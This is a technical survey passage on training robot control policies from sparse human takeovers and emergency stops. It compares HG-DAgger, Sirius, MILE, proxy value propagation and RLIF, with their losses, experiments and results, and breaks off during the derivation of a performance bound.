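# Learning from sparse human interventions in continuous control

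## What happens when a person takes over from a running policy

In learning from interventions, a person watches a robot, vehicle or simulated body run and steps in when it goes wrong. The machine acts under a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that picks an action for each situation. A training algorithm then improves the policy using the record of when the person stepped in and, often, what they did next. Most of the research concerns continuous control, where an action is a few real numbers, such as how far to move a gripper along each axis. Interventions in this setting are often sparse, so a supervisor may touch the controls for a second and then leave the machine alone for the next minute. Researchers disagree about how much a policy can learn from such a brief intervention, largely because they disagree about what an intervention teaches.

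### One episode of peg insertion

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested a seven-jointed arm on a common task, fitting a peg into a hole, with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The policy worked from camera images and sent ten commands a second. Each episode lasted at most 50 commands, or five seconds. The supervisor took control of the arm by touching a 3D mouse, a knob that moves in every direction, and gave control back by letting go.

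Suppose a policy is controlling a robot arm that carries a peg towards a hole. After two seconds, the arm drifts a few millimetres to the left and the peg catches on the rim, but the policy keeps pressing down. At step 30 the supervisor takes the mouse, lifts the peg, shifts it to the right and lets go at step 40. The policy then lowers the peg and finishes by step 48. This kind of intervention, in which a person controls the robot for some steps and then hands control back, is called a takeover. The person's actions in those ten steps are the correction.

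The standard terms here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves a policy by trial and error. The state s is the information available to the policy at a given step, here the camera images and the position of the gripper. The action a is the command. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) also included a peg task, and each command in its robot set-up was three numbers for the gripper's displacement plus an instruction to open or close it. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward r is a number for each step, and for a peg the natural choice is 1 when it goes in and 0 otherwise. A discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the figure Luo and colleagues used, success ten steps away is worth 0.90 and thirty steps away 0.74.

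The value function V(s) is a policy's expected discounted reward from state s onwards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and the policy chooses the rest. If lifting the jammed peg leads to success in ten steps and pressing on leads to success in thirty, then Q is 0.90 for lifting and 0.74 for pressing. Many experiments replace the human with a simulated supervisor, a program that decides when to intervene and what to do. It commonly intervenes when such a gap in Q exceeds a threshold.

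Every step of the episode goes into a replay buffer, which stores states, actions, rewards and next states. The buffer mixes steps chosen by the current policy, by older versions of it and by the person, and an off-policy algorithm can learn from all of them.

Soft actor-critic is the usual off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. One network, the critic, estimates Q from the buffer. A second, the actor, is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions with high estimates. The actor is needed because real-valued actions can't be listed and searched for the best one. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. The algorithm maximises the discounted sum of r + αH, where the entropy H measures how widely the policy spreads its actions in a state and α sets the weight of the bonus. Both Luo and colleagues and Teegavarapu and colleagues used RLPD, a descendant of soft actor-critic that mixes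 earlier data into the buffer and makes more updates per step of experience.

### Why people supervise instead of recording more demonstrations

The obvious alternative is behaviour cloning: recording a person doing the task and fitting a policy that predicts the person's action from the state. But the policy's actions determine which states come next. An error of two millimetres puts the peg where no demonstration went, and the policy's predictions are worse there, so the next error is larger. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, called these compounding errors and derived a bound that grows with the square of the episode length.

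Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the result as follows. Let the policy disagree with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then over T steps

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert. The reasoning is short. At each of T steps there is a chance of about ε of a first mistake, and a first mistake can spoil all the steps that remain, of which there are up to T. With ε = 0.001 and 200 steps, the extra cost can reach 40 out of a possible 200. If each mistake cost only its own step, it would be 0.2.

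They addressed this by training on the states that the learner itself visits. The bound then becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from the next step on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the bound grows linearly with T. For example, u is small if the wrong action jams a peg, but not if it drops a glass.

Later work has shown that the error can grow more slowly than the square of the episode length, or much faster. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. They showed that for a deterministic expert and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, the error grows only linearly with episode length, and not at all if the total reward has a fixed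 range. Their guarantee needs the learner to match the expert's action probabilities very closely, which is hard with real-valued actions because a predicted command almost never equals the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, built control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic policy fitted to demonstrations alone grows exponentially with episode length, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves.

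That exponential growth is a worst case, and it can be avoided without a supervisor. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two common practices in robotics avoid it under different conditions. The first is having the policy commit to several actions at a time, which works when the system is stable without feedback. The second is adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries from small pushes. They concluded that near-optimal imitation does not require repeated interaction with an expert. The case for supervising a running policy therefore has to be practical, based on which data are missing and how hard they are to collect.

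The practical case for training on interventions is fairly good. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) noted in *RaC* that models trained on more than 5,000 demonstrations still hang a T-shirt successfully only about 75% of the time, and that only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large robot dataset, contain any recovery from a mistake. People who record demonstrations try to do the task well, so they rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Hu and colleagues had operators take over when failure looked imminent, back the robot up to a familiar position and then complete the step. Training on these takeovers beat the earlier results with a tenth of the data. It also beat training on takeovers in which operators didn't back the robot up, so some of the gain came from how people intervened.

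More demonstrations help, up to a point. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors had a large effect with 100 demonstrations and only a modest one between 200 and 1,000. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), raising the number of ordinary successful human episodes from 200 to 800 increased first-attempt success from 55.0% to 73.8% but had a more limited effect on recovery. Takeovers focus data collection on recovery. The training recipe of *InfraVLA* (2026), a navigation system, takes this to an extreme. A supervisor takes over once the robot has left the demonstrated path and drives it back, and the training set keeps only the drive back.

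A person could also label the learner's states without taking control, by giving the correct action for each one. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, gave two reasons why this works badly. It wastes the person's time on states that no competent driver would reach. And because the suggestions don't move the car, the person can't feel what they do and tends to respond late and then overcorrect.

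### Timing, correction and silence

A takeover provides more information than the correction alone. Spencer and colleagues used the example of a rally car that starts to skid off the track. The driver grabs the wheel, recovers and hands control back. They divided the record of such an episode into three kinds of evidence.

- **Timing.** The person stepped in at this moment, so the steps just before it were bad.
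- **Correction.** The person's actions show what to do instead.
- **Silence.** The person let the earlier steps pass, so they were good enough, even if the person would have acted differently.

In the peg episode, steps 1 to about 20 count as acceptable, the last few steps before step 30 count as bad, and steps 30 to 40 are actions to copy. Where the bad steps begin is a judgement, which Spencer and colleagues left as a setting of the algorithm. They also allowed the first moments of the takeover to count as bad states, since a person can act well in a place where the robot should never have been. For example, when the driver takes over at the edge of the track, the steering is worth copying, but it is better to learn to stay near the middle.

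Each kind of evidence can mislead. People react late, so the timing may point at the wrong steps. Corrections may be poor, and Luo and colleagues gave the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the braking learns something, but much less than one that avoids getting so close. A supervisor who doesn't intervene may approve of the action, tolerate it, or be looking elsewhere. Even so, most steps in a sparsely supervised episode have no intervention, so a method that ignores them discards most of the record. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) centred *MILE* on these steps, modelling how people decide to intervene so that the lack of an intervention also gives information about the quality of the action. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) rests on the observation that people tend to take over when a robot has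 trouble entering a bottleneck, such as lining up a part, and to let go once it is through. The takeover then marks the hard part of the task as well as showing a way past it.

An emergency stop gives the learner much less information than a takeover because it ends the episode without showing a better action. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses emergency stops in its experiments because they are the simplest form of supervision to deploy. After each action a in state s, a simulated supervisor ends the episode with probability φ(s,a), a function called the intervention strategy. The learner receives only a yes-or-no intervention signal at each step, so it must learn from when the supervisor does and doesn't intervene, without any corrections. It also loses the chance to practise the rest of the task. After a takeover, the robot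 goes on to practise the later stages, whereas a policy that always jams the peg and gets stopped never practises the final push.

### How often, and how much each one reveals

Two common measures of how often people intervene can give very different results. The step intervention rate is the share of time steps under human control. The episode intervention rate is the share of episodes with at least one intervention. If a robot runs 200-step episodes and needs one 10-step takeover in each, its step rate is 5% and its episode rate is 100%. If it needs that takeover in only one episode out of twenty, the rates are 0.25% and 5%.

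Luo and colleagues tested a simulated supervisor that intervened at random, controlling 30%, 50% or 85% of steps. Even in the 30% setting, a new takeover begins within ten steps of the last one ending, so any episode longer than ten steps contains at least one, and the episode rate is 100% in all three settings. The number of takeovers is a third measure, and it doesn't always change in line with the other two. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, one method needed 36 takeovers and another needed 17, but the shares of steps under human control were much closer, at 25.2% and 18.1%. If the two runs were about equally long, takeovers under the second method lasted about 50% longer on average. The step rate is no use for emergency stops, because the person never controls a step.

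The informativeness of interventions is how much they reveal about the task, which none of these rates measures. It is high when all policies that minimize interventions do about equally well at the real task, and low when some of them do well and others badly. Pronovost and colleagues illustrated low informativeness with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor steps in whenever the lander descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid these interventions either by landing gently or by never going near the ground.

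How often a supervisor intervenes is a poor guide to how informative the interventions are. A supervisor who intervenes only when the policy plunges will do so in every episode of a beginner policy that always plunges, but each intervention gives the same narrow information. A supervisor who objects to any departure from the best action is far more informative, yet will hardly ever intervene on a policy that is nearly right. A supervisor who intervenes at random may do so often, but no policy can avoid these interventions better than another, so their timing provides no learning signal. Frequency depends on both the policy and the supervisor and usually falls as the policy improves, while informativeness depends on the supervisor's rule and the task.

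Recent overviews tend to sort methods by their machinery. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) separates methods that update the whole policy from those that keep it fixed and learn a small adjustment on top. *UniIntervene++* (2026) looks at how takeovers shape where the robot collects data, which corrective actions it executes and how the resulting steps enter learning. For a learner with few interventions, the more important disagreement is over what they are evidence of, and there are four main views:

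1. The corrections are what to learn from, because they show good actions in exactly the states where the policy fails.
2. The decision to intervene is enough, so a learner can treat each intervention as a penalty and work out for itself how to avoid the next one, with no task reward, no copying of corrections and no pull towards an earlier policy (signal-only learning).
3. Avoiding interventions leaves the task open, as with the lander that never lands, so the learner needs a further source of guidance, such as the prior policy π0 that it started from.
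4. Interventions are hints about where to explore, and a separate task reward should settle which behaviour is best.

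## The view that the corrections are what to learn from

The most direct way to use a takeover is to treat it as a short demonstration. The correction in the peg episode gives the learner ten examples of good actions in states that ordinary demonstrations tend to miss. At four numbers per command, that is forty numbers about what to do, whereas the timing of the takeover indicates only that something was wrong. A learner that knows only that pressing down was a mistake still has to find out by trial and error whether to lift, twist or shift the peg. Copying the correction requires no trial and error, reward or estimate of long-term value, so a few episodes can be enough to improve the policy.

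### HG-DAgger

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave this idea its standard form. They started from DAgger, the algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed for training on the states the learner visits. In DAgger the expert labels every state, and a weighted coin toss at each step decides whose action the machine executes. Drivers perceive the switching as lag, and their labels can get worse. HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, leaves the decision to the person:

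1. Clone a first policy from demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues used 10,000 labelled steps of driving.
2. Run the policy while a person watches. The person takes over when the car leaves the set of states they consider safe, drives it back and returns control.
3. Add the human-controlled steps to the dataset, each as a pair of what the policy's sensors recorded and what the person did. Discard the steps that the policy controlled.
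4. Retrain on the whole dataset, including the original demonstrations, and go back to step 2.

The loss on the new data is the logarithmic loss, −E[I(s) log π(aʰ|s)], where aʰ is the person's action and I(s) is 1 on human-controlled steps and 0 on all others.

The test task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues ran five rounds, each producing about 2,000 new labels except the last, which produced fewer because the policy seldom left the safe region. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and behaviour cloning policies each had one collision, and DAgger left the road once while behaviour cloning left it six times. Kelly and colleagues cautioned that this was too little driving for firm statistics, and they warned against using the method where a person can't spot danger and react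 quickly.

They did use the timing of takeovers to set a danger threshold. Their policy was an ensemble of networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed at the moment of each takeover. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. But they used the threshold only to flag risky states, and did not use the timing to train the policy.

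HG-DAgger is still a standard baseline. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) runs a version of it across several robots that share one policy. This version trains only on stretches where a human took every action, to filter out the hesitation and abrupt movements around the time control switches.

### Recovery without prevention

The main objection to copying corrections is that they begin too late. A person usually steps in after the policy has made a mistake, so the corrections show how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them. In a peg-insertion task, for example, the policy could learn to jam the peg and then lift it off the rim on every attempt.

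*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner trained only on corrections can become nearly as good as possible at copying recoveries and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. The loss covers only states after a takeover begins, so the steps that led to the takeover can't affect it. The proof applies only to training on corrections alone, whereas HG-DAgger also retrains on its original demonstrations. These show ordinary competent behaviour, and a large set of them should reduce the problem.

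Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, starting each algorithm from a single example drive. HG-DAgger learned to take a right turn without collisions after 223 human-controlled steps, fewer than the 311 that their own method needed. But it drove badly, weaving from side to side and steering jerkily. Its jerkiness was 0.0217 on their measure, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for the human. Most of its training data consisted of sharp recoveries, which it copied. The objection therefore held for driving quality but not for collisions.

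Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, turns the timing and the silence into constraints on a value function. Here Q(s,a) is a cost, so low values are good, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. B is a fixed threshold between acceptable and unacceptable. Each kind of evidence has a penalty for breaking its constraint:

- **Silence.** Q should be at most B, with penalty max(0, Q(s,a) − B).
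- **The last steps before a takeover.** Q should be above B, with penalty max(0, B − Q(s,a)).
- **Corrections.** The person's action a should cost less than every alternative a′, with penalty Σ max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)) over all a′.

The total loss is the first two penalties plus λ times the third. If λ is very large, the method reduces to HG-DAgger. On the car, Spencer and colleagues set λ to 1 and counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad.

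This answers the objection directly, because steering towards the wall is now heavily penalised even though the person hasn't yet touched the wheel. However, the method doesn't carry over unchanged to continuous control, because the third penalty compares the person's action with every alternative and so requires a finite list of actions. The car chose among 64 preset manoeuvres. Spencer and colleagues also proved that the first two penalties are enough to learn to stay in the acceptable region, even if the only feedback is emergency stops. That result gives considerable support to the view that the decision to intervene is enough.

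### Reweighting the policy's own steps

HG-DAgger discards most of the record, and *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* argued that this does harm. Without its own steps in the training set, a policy can change a great deal between rounds and start making mistakes in places it used to handle well. Intervention-weighted regression, the method introduced there, keeps both kinds of step and samples them in equal numbers. Its loss is

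‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²,

where the pairs marked I come from human-controlled steps and those marked R from the robot's own. In effect, each human step counts α times as much as a robot step, where α is the number of robot steps divided by the number of human steps. If the person controlled 100 steps out of 1,000, α is 9.

The argument for keeping the robot's steps comes from reinforcement learning. Let q be the distribution of trajectories in the dataset, p_π the distribution the policy produces and R the return. Then

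E_q[log R(τ) + log p_π(τ) − log q(τ)]

is a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's expected return. The person raises it by making the recorded episodes more successful while changing them as little as possible, which is roughly what a brief takeover does. Training then raises it further by cloning the recorded data. The bound penalises a dataset that is far from the policy's own behaviour, and a dataset of nothing but corrections is very far from it.

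The 2020 experiments used two simulated tasks: threading a rod through a ring, and putting a pod into a coffee machine and closing the lid. Every method received about the same number of additional human-controlled steps.

| Method | Threading (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
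| All steps kept, no rebalancing | 74.7% | not run |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On threading, HG-DAgger did no better than extra demonstrations, so collecting data where the policy fails was not enough by itself. When intervention-weighted regression trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, it still reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on the coffee task. The same corrections therefore helped much more when training also included the policy's own steps.

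But those steps include the ones that led to trouble, and intervention-weighted regression copies them too. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, dealt with this in a system called Sirius. They sorted steps into four classes: demonstrations, human-controlled steps, ordinary robot steps, and robot steps just before a takeover. The loss is −E[w(c) log π(a|s)], with weight

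w(c) = P*(c)/P(c),

where P(c) is the share of class c in the dataset and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Human-controlled steps get half of the total, steps just before a takeover get nothing, demonstrations keep their share and ordinary robot steps get what is left. Suppose a dataset is 20% demonstrations, 10% human-controlled steps, 10% steps just before a takeover and 60% ordinary robot steps. The weights are then 1, 5, 0 and 0.5.

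Liu and colleagues set the window before a takeover at 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react. In simulation, performance fell when they gave those steps the same weight as other robot steps, and when the human share went much above or below a half. Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots, although each task had only one operator. One of their results on memory is good evidence that corrections are valuable. On a nut-assembly task, they kept only 500 of more than 3,000 episodes, discarding those with the fewest interventions first, and the policy did at least as well as with the full set.

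Giving zero weight to the actions that led to a failure stops the policy from copying them, but leaves the training data with no better actions for those situations. *ARMADA* (2025), which adds automatic failure detection and rewinds the robot to an earlier point, cut the human intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Part of that difference may come from ARMADA's higher starting rate, since rewinding created more work for people in the first round.

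### Marking the overridden action as wrong

During a takeover the policy can go on proposing actions, even though the machine ignores them. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, a method first presented in 2023, used these proposals as examples of what not to do. They trained the critic to give the person's action aʰ a value of +1 and the overridden action aⁿ a value of −1:

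E[(Q(s,aʰ) − 1)² + (Q(s,aⁿ) + 1)²].

A second loss applies to every step, including those without an intervention:

E[(Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′))²],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over actions a′. This is the usual training rule for Q with the reward removed. It passes values backwards, so with γ = 0.99 an action that leads to a state whose best action is worth 1 is itself worth 0.99. The actor then learns from this critic in the usual way, so the method works with continuous actions.

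Peng and colleagues tried the simpler approach of using +1 and −1 as rewards, and the policy learned nothing useful. During a takeover the machine executes only the person's actions, so the data include the results of those actions but not what would have followed from the overridden ones. Every takeover step therefore earned +1, and the policy could collect the most reward by misbehaving until someone took control.

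A simulated car trained under real people's supervision with proxy value propagation reached its destination in 86% of test drives, compared with 47% for intervention-weighted regression and 5% for HG-DAgger. People controlled the car for 14,600 steps, compared with 35,800 and 39,000 for the other two methods. Without the second loss, the success rate fell to 22%, so most of the benefit came from using steps that no one had labelled. The method assumes good corrections, and Peng and colleagues reported that poor ones damage learning.

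As for the objection, the method penalises the overridden action, which HG-DAgger can't do. But its formula does little to discourage the steps that lead to a failure. In a state where a person has taken over, the best available action is the person's, which has a value of about 1, so the step that led to that state has a value of about 0.99. The method may therefore give a high value to jamming a peg, even though it gives a low value to pressing on once the peg is jammed. This can't have been a serious problem in the experiments, since people had to intervene less than with the other methods.

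Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, added a cloning term to the actor's loss, so that the actor minimises −E[Q(s,a)] − E[I(s) log π(aʰ|s)]. Their method, PVP4Real, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch in 15 minutes each, including about seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, the robot drove straight in all 20 trials, while a policy cloned from the same amount of human data did so in 25%. When following a person, the four-legged robot always handled a sharp turn that hadn't appeared in training, while the cloned policy never did. Cloning was the only comparison on the real robots, so these results show the value of interactive data but not how PVP4Real compares with HG-DAgger or Sirius.

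### MILE and the decision to intervene

Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning use fixed rules, such as a 15-step window, to interpret a supervisor's silence. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE (model-based intervention learning), instead models how the supervisor decides whether to intervene. It assumes that supervisors compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and take over if the difference is worth the effort. A summary from USC RASC, the University of Southern California's robotics centre, gives the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass on a counter. Most people would intervene if the glass were full of water, but fewer would if it were empty.

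The model has three parts. The person's own policy π_h chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), so better actions are more likely. The mental model π̂ is the person's expectation of what the robot will do, since they have to decide before they see its next action. The constant c is the effort of intervening. If the person has action a in mind, the probability that they intervene is

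Φ(Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a′)] − c),

where a′ is drawn from π̂ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The learner doesn't know Q, but it doesn't need to. Because π_h is proportional to exp Q, a difference between two Q-values equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Averaging over the actions the person might have in mind gives

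p(intervene | s) = E_a[Φ(E_a′[log π_h(a|s) − log π_h(a′|s)] − c)],

with a drawn from π_h and a′ from π̂. Suppose the person is nine times as likely to choose their intended action as the one they expect from the robot. The difference in logarithms is about 2.2. With c = 1, the chance of a takeover is Φ(1.2), or 88%. If the two actions are equally likely, it is Φ(−1), or 16%. If the controls are awkward and c is 3, even the ninefold preference leads to a takeover only 21% of the time.

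Training fits two networks. One stands in for π̂. The other stands in for π_h and is also the policy that the robot will run. The loss is the average of two terms. The first covers every step and measures how well the model predicted whether the person would intervene:

J₁ = −mean[ν log p + (1 − ν) log(1 − p)],

where ν is 1 if the person intervened and 0 if not, and p is the predicted probability. The second is HG-DAgger's cloning loss on the corrections, J₂ = −mean[log π(aʰ|s)].

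J₁ provides a training signal even when the person doesn't intervene. At such a step, the loss falls if p falls, and p falls if the policy gives more probability to what the person expected the robot to do. Training therefore moves the policy towards its earlier behaviour at that step. This effect fades once the difference is too small to justify a takeover, so the policy can still shift towards a slightly better action. Intervention-weighted regression, by contrast, treats the robot's action as correct when the person doesn't intervene. At a takeover, J₁ pushes the policy away from the expected action and J₂ pulls it towards the correction.

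Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with three imitation methods (HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression and Sirius) and with RLIF, the signal-based method of Luo and colleagues. They used four simulated tasks and equal numbers of interventions. MILE scored highest on two tasks, tied with the three imitation methods on a lunar lander and tied with RLIF on peg insertion. These tests favoured MILE because the simulated supervisor used MILE's own model to decide when to intervene.

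In the robot test, a real person supervised a six-jointed arm. The arm had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box, using camera images and the position of its gripper. The starting policy, cloned from 120 demonstrations, couldn't do the task. In each of six rounds, the person supervised three episodes and the policy was then retrained. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, or 12 episodes, while the other methods barely improved.

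That test compared MILE only with other imitation methods. Korkmaz and Bıyık left out RLIF because it had done less well in simulation, although it had beaten HG-DAgger in Luo and colleagues' own experiments. The robot result therefore shows that MILE learns more from a few corrections than other methods that copy them, but it doesn't show that copying corrections works better than learning from the intervention signal alone. The other imitation methods were also at a disadvantage because they normally keep the original demonstrations in their training data, and here they had only the intervention episodes. In a simulated drawer-opening task, they became competitive with MILE once they had some expert demonstrations.

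In a study with ten participants on the same robot task, MILE's model was better at predicting when people would intervene than an ordinary neural network classifier, and better than always guessing that they wouldn't. But MILE does little about late corrections. Its model uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledged that people sometimes wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before they step in. If someone intervenes two seconds late, MILE counts those two seconds as approval, whereas Sirius would discard them.

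### Changing how people correct

Some recent work changes data collection so that corrections come earlier. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), operators use an extended-reality preview to correct the robot before an error happens. The corrections then start from states that are still good, so copying them can teach the robot to prevent errors. However, operators have to judge plans as well as watch for visible failures.

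Other methods make the handover of control less abrupt. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) notes that takeovers often push the robot into states far from those its policy normally visits. Its method instead learns a small adjustment to the existing policy, and requests an intervention when the measured contact forces differ from the predicted ones. *BlenDAgger* (2026) mixes the person's commands with the policy's, and beat HG-DAgger by at least 30 percentage points on both of its real-world tasks.

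The gap before a takeover can also be filled in later. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) relabels the robot's earlier unsupervised steps using later policies trained on human corrections. If a later policy has learned to line up the peg, its actions can replace the ones that led to the jam, without a reward or any more of the person's time.

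## The view that the decision to intervene is enough

Copying corrections works only as well as the corrections themselves, and people who supervise robots often can't give good ones. A person with a 3D mouse is less precise than a well-tuned controller, and the safety driver in the earlier example brakes too late to teach much. But these people can usually tell that something is going wrong, even when they can't correct it well. Luo and colleagues therefore trained the policy on the decision to intervene and not on the correction. They presented this method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback (RLIF), at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

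The idea had precedents. Spencer and colleagues had proved that emergency stops alone can teach a policy to stay in an acceptable region. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine's LAND (2020), which Luo and colleagues described as closely related, trained a model to predict where a user would halt a robot and then avoided those states. RLIF needs no such model. It changes only the rewards in the data, so it works with any off-policy algorithm, including those for continuous actions.

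### From interventions to rewards

RLIF follows the same loop as HG-DAgger, with reinforcement learning in place of cloning:

1. Put a few earlier trajectories in the replay buffer, with every reward set to 0.
2. Run the policy while a supervisor watches and takes over at times.
3. Give a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to every other step, including those that the supervisor controls.
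4. Add all the steps to the buffer, train the policy on the whole buffer, and go back to step 2.

In the peg episode, the supervisor takes the mouse at step 30, so step 29 gets −1 and the other 47 steps get 0. The critic's usual training rule passes this penalty back to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99 and no later intervention, Q is about −1 at step 29, −0.90 at step 19 and −0.75 at step 1. If shifting the peg to the right at step 19 would have avoided the jam, that action is worth 0, so training moves the policy towards it. RLIF can therefore teach prevention, which a policy can't learn from corrections alone, as well as recovery.

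The corrections still contribute as experience. When the supervisor lifts the jammed peg, the buffer gains an example of an action in that state that led to no further intervention, and the critic gives it a value near 0. The training objective doesn't include a term for imitating the lift, so the policy can learn to twist the peg instead if that works as well.

RLIF's reward of 0 for steps under human control matters because Peng and colleagues had found that a reward of +1 for the person's actions taught the policy to misbehave until someone took over. Under RLIF, a step under human control gets no more reward than a step without an intervention, and the step before a takeover gets −1, so the policy never gains by provoking the supervisor.

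Putting the whole penalty on one step is crude, because the mistake may have come earlier. RLIF relies on its critic to learn which earlier actions led to the intervention, which takes data. *Res-HIL* (2026), which uses a task reward as well as penalties, spreads each penalty over several steps before an intervention, with the largest share on the last step. It penalises interventions only up to a set number per episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

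RLIF gives no reward for finishing the task. If the supervisor never intervenes, the policy scores 0, the highest possible total, whether or not the peg is in the hole. Discounting also somewhat favours stalling, since an intervention 30 steps away lowers the total by 0.74 and an immediate one lowers it by 1. The method therefore relies on the supervisor to intervene when the policy stalls as well as when it makes obvious errors. Pronovost and colleagues criticised RLIF because a less demanding supervisor leaves the task under-specified.

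### The data that RLIF starts with

RLIF is the main example of signal-only learning, but the original version also learned from existing trajectories. In simulation, the buffer started with 10 to 50 trajectories from expert datasets. On the robot, it started with five trajectories that Luo and colleagues had collected by hand and described as suboptimal. They removed the rewards from the simulated data but kept the actions. Because every reward in these trajectories is 0, the critic learns that behaving this way leads to no interventions.

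This early data may have had a large influence because of the training algorithm, RLPD. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD, which draws half of every training batch from a fixed earlier dataset, whatever the dataset's size. Luo and colleagues used batches of 256 steps and reported that they hadn't modified RLPD. If they kept the even split, 128 steps in each robot batch came from the five starting trajectories. Those trajectories held about 250 steps in total, at 50 steps per episode, so each step would have appeared in roughly every second batch.

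RLPD's other changes to soft actor-critic address learned critics' tendency to give very high values to untried actions. The actor then moves towards those actions, and the estimates can keep climbing. This would be especially harmful in RLIF, where no true return is above 0, because any untried action with a positive estimate would look better than never being interrupted.

Ball and colleagues limited the problem with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. The critic computes Q(s,a) = wᵀf(s,a), where f(s,a) is a vector of features and w holds the weights of the last layer. Layer normalisation fixes the length of the feature vector, so the size of Q can't exceed a limit set by w, even for an action far from the data. The policy can still explore because this limit doesn't tie it to the old trajectories.

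RLPD's extra updates per step of experience make overfitting more likely, so it also trains an ensemble of critics. Luo and colleagues made four updates per step on the robot and between one and fifteen in simulation.

### The supervisor that RLIF assumes

Learning from the timing of interventions can work only if the timing carries information. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues split the supervisor into two parts, which can differ in quality. The expert policy π_exp decides what to do during a takeover. The reference policy π_ref has a Q-function, Q_ref, that the supervisor uses to judge actions. The probability of an intervention in state s is

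- β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,
- 1 − β, otherwise.

The supervisor therefore usually intervenes when, according to the reference, the expert's action is worth over δ more than the policy's. In the peg example, lifting is worth 0.90 and pressing on is worth 0.74. If δ = 0.1, the difference of 0.16 is large enough that a supervisor whose expert would lift intervenes with probability β.

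Luo and colleagues set β to about 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of a false alarm at every acceptable step. Even with a perfect policy, 92% of 50-step episodes would include at least one false alarm. These false alarms add noise, but acceptable actions still bring far fewer penalties than bad ones, so the critic can learn the difference with enough data.

In practice they replaced the fixed margin δ with a relative one, and the supervisor intervened when 0.97 × Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) was greater than Q_ref(s, π(s)), which is a tolerance of 3% for positive values. Most people can see that a peg has jammed, but it is much harder to tell that one command, lasting a tenth of a second, is 4% worse than another. The everyday claim that mistakes are easy to notice is much better support for assuming that people can spot a jam than for assuming that they can spot such a small difference between commands.

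### A bound on the distance from the best policy

Luo and colleagues also derived a guarantee. Let V(π) be the expected discounted task reward under policy π, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. Let π* be the best policy for the task, and let π̃ be a policy that avoids interventions as well as possible. Then

V(π*) − V(π̃) ≤ min{V(π*) − V(π_ref), V(π*) − V(π_exp)} + δε/(1 − γ).

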